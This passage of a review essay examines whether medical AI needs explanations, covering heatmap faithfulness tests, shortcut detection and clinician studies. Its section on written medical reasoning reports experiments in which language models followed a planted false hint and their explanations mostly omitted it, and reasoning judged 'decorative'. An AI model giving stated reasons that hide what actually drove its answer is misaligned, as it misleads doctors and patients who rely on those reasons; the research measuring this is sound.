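None of these methods gives a doctor a complete account of how a model reached its answer, so it matters whether the doctor needs one. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two opposing positions. On the Explanation View, clinicians may use a black-box model's output only if they have a post hoc explanation of why the model produced it. On the Validation View, they may use it without an explanation if the system has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and devices.

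### What a doctor owes the patient

The usual argument for explanations starts from the doctor's duties:

1. A doctor must be able to justify a recommendation to the patient, who decides whether to accept it.
2. A doctor who does not know why a model gave its advice cannot justify a recommendation that rests on it.
3. Doctors should therefore not base recommendations on a model's advice unless they have an explanation of it.

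Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. If she asks why this is better than a smaller operation, her doctor can only answer that the system is usually right. Holm accepts that a good track record may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

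The example is persuasive, but the woman lacks evidence about the operations. A trial comparing them in women like her would answer her question even if nobody knew how the model had ranked them, but a chart showing that her age added 12 points would not, however faithful it was to the model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, similarly argue that doctors must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. They suggest that systems rank several suitable treatments instead of naming only the most effective.

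The second premise is therefore false whenever the doctor can find independent grounds for the advice. It is much more plausible when there are none, for example when a model predicts cancer years ahead from a mammogram that shows no tumour.

Some critics add that nobody can fairly hold doctors responsible for advice they could not understand. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding the machinery. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors cannot tell from a melanoma score of 0.31 alone whether the model has made a mistake, whereas radiologists learn to recognize and allow for a scanner's common faults, such as the blur when a patient moves.

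### Proven reliability

The philosopher Alex London, whom Holm cites, compares black-box models with treatments that doctors already use. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. They are right to do so because trials have shown that it does. If trials can justify using a drug that nobody can explain, they should also be able to justify using a black-box model.

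Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong.

Durán and Jongsma develop a more general view called computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For software that calculates chemotherapy doses, the evidence of reliability would include:

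- tests against known answers and experimental data
- checks that the results are not a by-product of how the developers built the model
- a record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanations leave the question of trust unresolved. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to taking a heatmap on faith, but by their own standard an explanation program would deserve trust if tests showed it was reliable. They are also inconsistent about transparency, since they state that their theory does not require it but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

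Some argue that a reliable result does not settle what to do. For example, an accurate model might find that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are being cautious and both believe the model, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because lithium tablets are the same in every hospital, even if patients respond differently, whereas a model's accuracy also depends on things like the camera and how staff record data. Moleanalyzer-Pro, for example, missed far more melanomas in the Australian clinics than in earlier studies. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) cite this kind of instability, along with shortcuts and bias against some groups of patients,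 as reasons to supervise AI more closely than other treatments. They add that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control.

Validation can also miss a fault. In a well-known example, a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients in most danger. A doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering the risk would probably have noticed the problem.

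Defenders of validation can correctly reply that the model was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it had not been tested on. But a trial of that decision would have endangered patients to discover something that a list of risk factors could have shown beforehand. Cinà and colleagues recommend using explanations in this way, to reject implausible models before a trial. They consider the choice between explanation and validation a false one, since every model needs thorough testing anyway.

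### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote her main objection to explaining black boxes instead. An explanation that was completely faithful to the black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and a doctor cannot tell whether the current patient is one of them.

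This argument counts against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a simple formula that imitates it, but not against partial explanations. In the earlier example, the model predicted a 50% melanoma risk for a patient and would have predicted 14% without the lesion feature. That explanation is entirely true, even though it is far from a complete description of the model.

Holm also replies that the ideal gas law simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand real ones. Physicists know when that law breaks down, for instance at very high pressure, but heatmaps come with no similar guide to when they fail. Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to reach the standard of tested scientific models.

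Rudin's proposal depends on her claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy. Borra and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability fundamental, because simple models such as decision trees often cannot capture the detail in medical images. When the input is a list of facts about a patient, a simple model may lose no accuracy. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods. They defend post hoc explanations but advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. The concept models for knees and moles also did about as well as ordinary networks, although the one for birds did slightly worse.

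An interpretable model might be worth using even if it is less accurate, because patients depend on the doctor and the model together. Suppose that a black box misses 10 of 100 melanomas and an interpretable model misses 12, with equal numbers of false alarms. If the doctor catches one of the black box's 10 misses, together they find 91 melanomas. The interpretable model is the better choice if its readable steps help the doctor catch more than three of its 12 misses. Only experiments with doctors can show whether the steps help that much.

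### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mammography is a harder test of Rudin's claim than knees or moles. Mirai, a deep learning model, estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2022), it converts each of the four standard X-ray views into a list of numbers, merges the lists, and combines the result with risk factors such as age, family history and hormonal history. If the clinic has not recorded these factors, the model estimates them from the images.

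*Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) notes that the image patterns Mirai has learned are still unknown. The paper proposes searching for patterns shared by many patients and testing how each is associated with the predicted risk, since a heatmap covers only one image at a time.

*Mammo-FM* (2025) explains that AsymMirai bases its prediction on how much the left and right breasts differ, which a radiologist can picture. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) credits AsymMirai with the insight that this asymmetry correlates strongly with future cancer risk. This gives Rudin some support, because one understandable comparison seems to capture much of the useful information. But AsymMirai compares lists of numbers that a deep network has computed from images of the two breasts. A radiologist can understand the comparison without knowing what in the images makes the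 numbers differ.

Newer models do not settle the question. *Mammo-FM* gives both designs a new image-reading network and trains both to reproduce Mirai's risk scores. The more readable version therefore learns from a black box, so it is a poor example of doing without one. *STA-Risk* (2025) compares the two breasts and tracks changes over the years. It outperformed four leading models on two sets of mammograms, but it is a transformer, a type of deep network that is no easier to read than Mirai. Its improvement might come from the earlier mammograms rather than the opaque design. A fair test would give a readable model and an opaque one the same images of the same women.

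In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers interpretable design more promising than post hoc explanation or reliabilism. For Grote, opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that doctors make good decisions with it. By that standard, an interpretable model that performs worse in new hospitals would have little advantage.

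### The interpretability gap

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), whose argument Cinà and colleagues summarise, accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but deny that current explanations can justify a decision about one patient. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to work out why they mattered. This limit, described earlier, is called the interpretability gap. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs, doctors are likely to assume that the model's reason matches their own. They cannot check that reason against the model, so it does not justify the decision. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead rely on thorough validation in many different populations, including evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately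 affected.

Explanations in clinical terms are easier for doctors to interpret. For this reason, Chanda and colleagues designed their melanoma system to name the signs it detects. Cinà and colleagues argue that the criticism that explanations are hard to interpret applies mainly to images, where a single pixel has no meaning. In a health record, body mass index and blood glucose have clinical meaning, so a doctor who learns that they drove a prediction can consider whether that is sensible.

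If a model uses both test results and which tests a patient has had, a chart that lists "glucose" as a factor may not show whether the model responded to a high reading or to the test being ordered, and most doctors would assume it was the reading.

Validation is similarly limited when it comes to an individual patient. A model that is right 90% of the time is wrong about one patient in ten, and a doctor can't tell from the accuracy rate which patient that is.

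### When the doctor and the model disagree

Suppose an experienced dermatologist thinks a mole is melanoma, but a well-validated model classes it as harmless. Hatherley and colleagues call the difficulty of rationally settling such a disagreement the reconciliation problem. Arithmetic provides part of the answer.

Take 1,000 suspicious moles, of which 300 are melanomas. The dermatologist recognises 80% of the melanomas and 70% of the harmless moles, while the model recognises 90% and 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree as follows:

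| | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dermatologist suspects melanoma | 24 | 168 | 12.5% |
| Only the model suspects melanoma | 54 | 98 | 35.5% |

Durán and Jongsma argue that deciding whom to believe does not settle what to do. When only the dermatologist suspects melanoma, the model is right seven times out of eight. The dermatologist should still remove the mole, because a one-in-eight chance of melanoma is too high to ignore. When only the model suspects melanoma, the dermatologist is right more often than the model, despite being less accurate overall, because most of the moles are harmless, but removing the mole is still safer.

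So far the dermatologist has not needed an explanation. An explanation would help if it tended to look different when the model was wrong. Suppose it reveals an obvious fault, such as reliance on a pen mark, in 12 of the 24 melanomas in the first row and 12 of the 168 harmless moles. If the dermatologist sees the fault, the chance of melanoma rises from 12.5% to 50%. If not, it falls to about 7%. But if the fault appeared in the same proportion of both groups, the chance would stay at 12.5% and the explanation would add nothing, however convincing it looked.

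*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* favours contrastive explanations, which add a counterfactual to a list of the most influential features. Such explanations might make faults easier to spot, but only if they are faithful to the model.

Sometimes a doctor needs to know only what information the model received. If a patient reports that a mole has doubled in size since the spring, and the model received only one photograph, the dermatologist has important evidence that the model's score does not reflect.

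The dermatologist also needs to separate reasons to suspect melanoma, such as an irregular border, from reasons to rely on the model, such as its record with similar patients. That record is a reason to take the model's score seriously, whatever explanation comes with it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose giving reasons of the second kind through "institutional explanations", which would cover how the company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the clinicians who would use it.

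Mixing up the two can make a doctor overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues observe that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, yet people still rely on them. An explanation that does not match how a model reached its output can likewise draw attention to a mole's irregular border that the doctor had overlooked. But if the doctor had already seen the border, the explanation adds no new evidence, and treating it as independent confirmation would count the same border twice.

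The distinction also affects accountability. A dermatologist who removes the mole can cite the border, the growth and the remaining risk. One who leaves it because of the model's score has to rely on the model's record, and may have to show that the record applies to this patient, which depends partly on whether the hospital tested the model on its own patients. If software acts without a doctor, nobody is there to check whether the record applies. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), who reviewed the arguments on both sides, find a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

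## Tests of whether explanations describe the model correctly

An explanation can expose a model's mistakes only if it describes the model correctly. Researchers can test this without doctors by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation is consistent with the effect of the change. Doctors cannot learn how the model reached its answer from an explanation that fails, though passing does not show that an explanation helps them.

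### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. A heatmap that looked the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels could not explain how either network connected a picture to its label.

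Grad-CAM passed both tests, and so did plain gradients, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the score. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients to get a cleaner picture, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model or training data. This helps explain why people found them convincing, since an object's outline usually looks like a sensible thing to highlight.

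With integrated gradients, another common method, randomising the model's weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the prediction, but the shape of a bird remained visible in the heatmap. A person checking by eye could easily have missed the change.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test with eight methods on chest X-rays. To pass, a heatmap had to change at least as much as it would if the X-ray were swapped for another patient's. Five methods failed on a network that detects collapsed lungs, and two failed on one that detects pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed again, but so did Guided Backprop, so developers should repeat the test on their own network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong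 region.

### Removing and restoring parts of the image

A deletion test checks whether the regions that a heatmap highlights affect the model's score. A program removes regions one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records the score after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the regions in the same order. The score should then rise quickly if the heatmap is faithful. The area under the resulting curve summarises each test, and a small area is better for deletion and a large one for insertion.

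Suppose a photograph has four patches of equal size: a ruler, the mole's edge, the mole's centre and plain skin. The network has learned to rely on rulers. It gives a blank image a melanoma score of 0.10. The ruler adds 0.50 to that score, the edge 0.20, the centre 0.10 and the skin nothing. One heatmap ranks the patches in that order. Another ranks the edge first, then the centre, the skin and the ruler.

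| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap that ranks the ruler first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Heatmap that ranks the mole's edge first | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For the first heatmap, the midpoints of the four steps are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the area is 0.30. The insertion areas are 0.70 for the first heatmap and 0.40 for the second. The heatmap that shows the model's reliance on the ruler therefore correctly scores better on both tests, although the other looks more medically plausible.

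A program that removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, and the network may react to the fill itself. If a black square lowered the score sharply wherever it was placed, the two heatmaps would seem about equally faithful.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a similar problem with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch. The fourth, attention masking, made the network skip it, which is possible because the network is a transformer and processes an image as separate patches. The table gives the deletion areas for three heatmap methods and for patches removed in random order.

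| How the program removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Used the darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Made the network skip it | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black squares, Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random order. A researcher who had tried only black squares would have concluded that the heatmaps were hardly better than chance. When the network skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM's lead over random order grew to 0.176. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout also swapped first and second place depending on the type of removal, but they were too close for their order to mean much.

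Comparisons can also mislead when the methods explain different things. Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each diagnosis, while an attention map is the same for all of them. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three diagnoses, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for a simple attention map. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came largely from targeting a specific diagnosis. That is still useful to a doctor who wants to know why the network predicted "malignant", but it does not show that gradients are generally better than attention at finding what affects a prediction.

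The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to a model however accurate the model is. This is true, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Many studies instead compare the heatmap with an outline a radiologist has drawn around the disease. One measure is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 40, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. An easier test, the pointing game, checks only whether the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the outline.

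*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used both measures to test seven heatmap methods on ten chest X-ray findings. A second group of radiologists drew their own outlines to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hottest point was inside the outline 29.4% less often. It did worst on small or intricate shapes, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% lower than the second group's. It beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

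The networks recognised devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, yet the heatmap's hottest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place, or the networks may have recognised these patients by something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot distinguish a poor heatmap from a faithful heatmap of a poor model.

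Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines of collapsed lungs in their training and validation data into one map and used it for every patient. This fixed map scored 0.142 for locating the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and four of the eight heatmap methods did significantly worse. The best heatmap method, XRAI, scored 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to draw outlines. But XRAI failed the weight test on both types of X-ray, so it was not sensitive enough to what the network had learned.

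These results can diverge because an outline records where a radiologist sees disease, so the overlap measures agreement with that radiologist. In the ruler example, the faithful heatmap would fail the pointing game because its hottest patch is outside the mole, while the misleading one would pass. The comparison would test faithfulness only if researchers already knew that the model relied on the disease, which is usually what they want the heatmap to show.

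Researchers still evaluate heatmaps by how well they agree with clinicians' judgment. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, all from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines. Neither figure measures whether the highlighted regions affected the model's output.

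Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localization and faithfulness in the same networks. The networks identified three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI slices. Some were trained normally. For others, training also involved making an altered copy of each image, such as a mirror image, and penalising the network if the copy's heatmap was not altered in the same way. Training never used the tumour outlines.

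| | Ordinary training | With the heatmap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness produced three different results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the normal variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues used only one random starting point for training. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a small increase or decrease in faithfulness, but it does show that researchers cannot infer a gain in faithfulness from better agreement with the outlines.

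In this dataset, a heatmap that highlights areas outside the tumour might correctly show what the model used. With ordinary training, the networks identified 94.9% of pituitary tumours, but the heatmap's hottest point was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of them. Akter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model can predict the tumour type in these images from other information, such as the surrounding anatomy and which slice the developers had selected.

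### Shortcuts that explanations miss

Researchers have found shortcuts in many medical models. A network for hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A skin cancer network gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when they had ink around them, which surgeons use to mark suspicious moles. Pneumonia networks learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from, which helped because pneumonia was much more common among one hospital's images. Some COVID-19 networks were trained on X-rays of infected and uninfected people that came from different collections, and they learned the differences between the collections.

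In a famous demonstration of how explanations might reveal such faults, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They had deliberately trained the network to do this, so they knew what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they don't already know about. They trained networks to estimate children's age group from X-rays of the hand. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if it switched fewer than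 10%.

Each result shows a different limit on what heatmaps can reveal:

- When the image contained a tag, the faulty network's heatmaps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which would highlight only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.
- The sound network's heatmaps also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, although that network ignored it. A developer could have rejected a good model.
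- When the image contained no tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign that the network was faulty.
- No method reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. When the network was faulty and nobody had warned them about possible cues, the median rating was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only the group using a concept test rejected it, with a median rating of 2. In a concept test, the user supplies examples of a suspected cue and a program measures how much the network's output depends on it.

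*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Even if a method scores well, someone has to notice the cue in the explanation and recognise that it has no medical meaning.

### Models that answer questions about X-rays

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, often come with heatmaps of their attention weights. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the heatmaps of six such models or model versions on chest X-rays in three ways. They compared the heatmaps first with boxes that radiologists had drawn around disease, and then with more precise outlines. Third, they hid up to 256 squares of the image one at a time and checked whether the heatmap gave the highest ranks to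 the squares that most weakened the model's answer when hidden. They also examined two ordinary networks trained to classify chest X-rays.

One study concludes that every vision-language model failed at least one of three tests, while both classifiers passed all three. In the first test, heatmaps from the basic version of Google's MedGemma overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than with boxes of random size (0.048). In the second, no heatmap method placed more than 22% of its total inside the outlines.

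The third test, which is the most direct, compared how attention and importance ranked the squares. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's were about +0.06. These correlations are all small and their sign is inconsistent, which suggests that the heatmaps had almost nothing to do with which squares mattered.

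LLaVA-RAD, a model for reading X-rays, had a positive correlation (0.14), but this is misleading because 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image. Hiding squares of the image could therefore hardly affect its answers, so a bright region on its heatmap was nearly meaningless.

The attention weights of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, are not available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the model by hiding parts of the image. They compared hiding the diseased area, which a radiologist had boxed, with hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the boxed area weakened the model's answer much more, so the model was using the diseased area. On another dataset, the difference could have been due to chance.

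The evidence against the vision-language models' heatmaps is stronger than the evidence for the classifiers', so the contrast between them is less clear than the overall verdict suggests. One classifier, a DenseNet, placed 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, about the same as the best result from a vision-language model (21.4%). Its heatmap beat a random one on the insertion test, but only by 0.690 to 0.666. The hidden-square correlations cover only the vision-language models, so they cannot show whether the classifiers would have done better.

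### Written medical reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This reasoning can be medically correct and complete even if it did not produce the answer, so grading its content cannot show whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest gap in current evaluations and argues that, to test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

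In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model listed up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

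This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used all of them might also give the same answer if one were removed. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing clues corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and they interpret this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. But ChatGPT initially got 92 of the 100 questions right, so the correction rate is based on only eight. Its overall accuracy fell by two percentage points.

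Their experiment with hints is more convincing because they knew what had changed most of the answers. They added a sentence to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect, and the doctor might see only a medical argument for that diagnosis.

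In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests on 14 language models. In one test, they changed a medically relevant detail in the question, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", one model still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

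Keeping the same answer was usually defensible. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions, and there were none where both thought the correct answer had clearly changed. It is more telling that the new detail appeared in the written reasoning only 10.5% of the time. A model could have used the detail without including it in the reasoning, so Xu, Gao and colleagues ran two further tests that avoid this problem. They cut, reordered or altered the written reasoning and let the model continue from there, which changed accuracy by less than two points in 12 of the 14 models. They also had nine models answer without written reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points.

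These results show that the models rarely needed the written reasoning to get the answer. They do not prove that the models did not use it the first time, because a model given damaged reasoning still had the question and could have worked out the answer again. If the answers had changed, that result would have been ambiguous too. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that a model may follow altered reasoning simply because it tends to defer to whatever text it receives.

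Xu, Gao and colleagues therefore call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, and reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful because a doctor can check its claims, such as whether a drug prevents mountain sickness, however the model reached its answer. But a sound argument does not show that the model considered this patient's details. The tests used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger models or to notes about real patients.

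### What developers and auditors can still use

Heatmaps can still suggest what to test. If several heatmaps highlight a hospital tag, a developer can add the tag to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count how many predictions change. This test is necessary because heatmaps can also highlight cues that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the diagnosis that the cue would favour. A developer who looks only at images without the cue, or at the heatmap for another diagnosis, may miss the model's reliance on it.

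A list of suspected cues has to come from people who know how the hospital collects its data. Clinicians and technicians may know, for instance, that one ward uses a portable scanner or that doctors mark the moles they intend to remove. A concept test can then check each cue if it is visible and somebody can supply examples of it.

If doctors need to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to outline it. For a vision-language model, an auditor can start by withholding the image. If nearly all the answers stay the same, there is little point in studying the heatmaps. To test written reasoning, the auditor can reverse a decisive fact, such as a drug allergy, and see whether the recommendation changes.

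The same approach can help establish what went wrong in a single case. Suppose a network missed a melanoma in a photograph that contains a pen mark. An investigator can digitally remove the mark and run the photograph through the network again. If the score rises sharply, the mark probably contributed to the error, whatever the heatmap showed. This requires the hospital to keep the original image and the manufacturer to keep the version of the model that scored it.

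## Experiments on cancer diagnosis

To test whether explanations improve diagnosis, researchers have to compare how accurately doctors diagnose when they get the same AI advice with and without an explanation. If the comparison is instead between doctors using an explained AI system and doctors working on their own, the whole improvement may come from the AI's answer.

Few studies test how explanations affect clinicians. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, examined 37 papers from 2019 and 93 from 2023 on AI for skin lesions. Only three from each year compared dermatologists' performance with and without AI, which is easier than testing the effect of explanations.

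In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images twice, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the network's advice and of practice, because a bright spot on a heatmap also shows where the network has found something, and the radiologists were seeing each image for the second time.

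*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative design, which separates the effect of an explanation from that of the AI prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 could be due to chance. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% were incorrect.

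### Named signs of melanoma

Chanda and colleagues used the same three steps in a larger experiment on melanoma. Their system, described earlier, diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two named signs. Training penalised the network when its heatmap for a sign differed from the region dermatologists had outlined. This makes the heatmaps more plausible, but the brain tumour experiment by Akter and colleagues suggests it does not necessarily make them more faithful.

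The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 images (14 lesions and one repeat), and half of the lesions were melanomas. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, and nobody told them that the lesions were the same:

1. In the first phase, they worked alone. They also chose the signs that supported each diagnosis and marked them on the image.
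2. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis and knew its overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless moles it classes correctly).
3. In the third, they also saw the signs the AI had detected, an outline of each important region, and a note on whether the evidence for a sign was strong or weak.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
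| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by about 6 points. The explanation added another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

The agreement figures allow a rough check on whether explanations helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. The system diagnosed about 81% of these images correctly. Given the totals in the table, agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen from about 80% to 82%, and agreement with its wrong ones from about 63% to 68%, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to 14. This resembles the example of the invented doctor in the first section, where explanations mainly increased compliance, but the effect here is much smaller.

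However, the evidence for harm is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the true change could be a slight fall or a substantial rise. Some clinicians would also have made the same mistake unaided, so agreement does not by itself show reliance.

Even with explanations, the clinicians were still about 8 points less accurate than the system. They would have done better on these images by accepting every diagnosis, so rejecting good advice lowered their accuracy more than accepting bad advice did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data to study a different arrangement, in which the clinician and the AI judge each case independently and a rule combines their answers.

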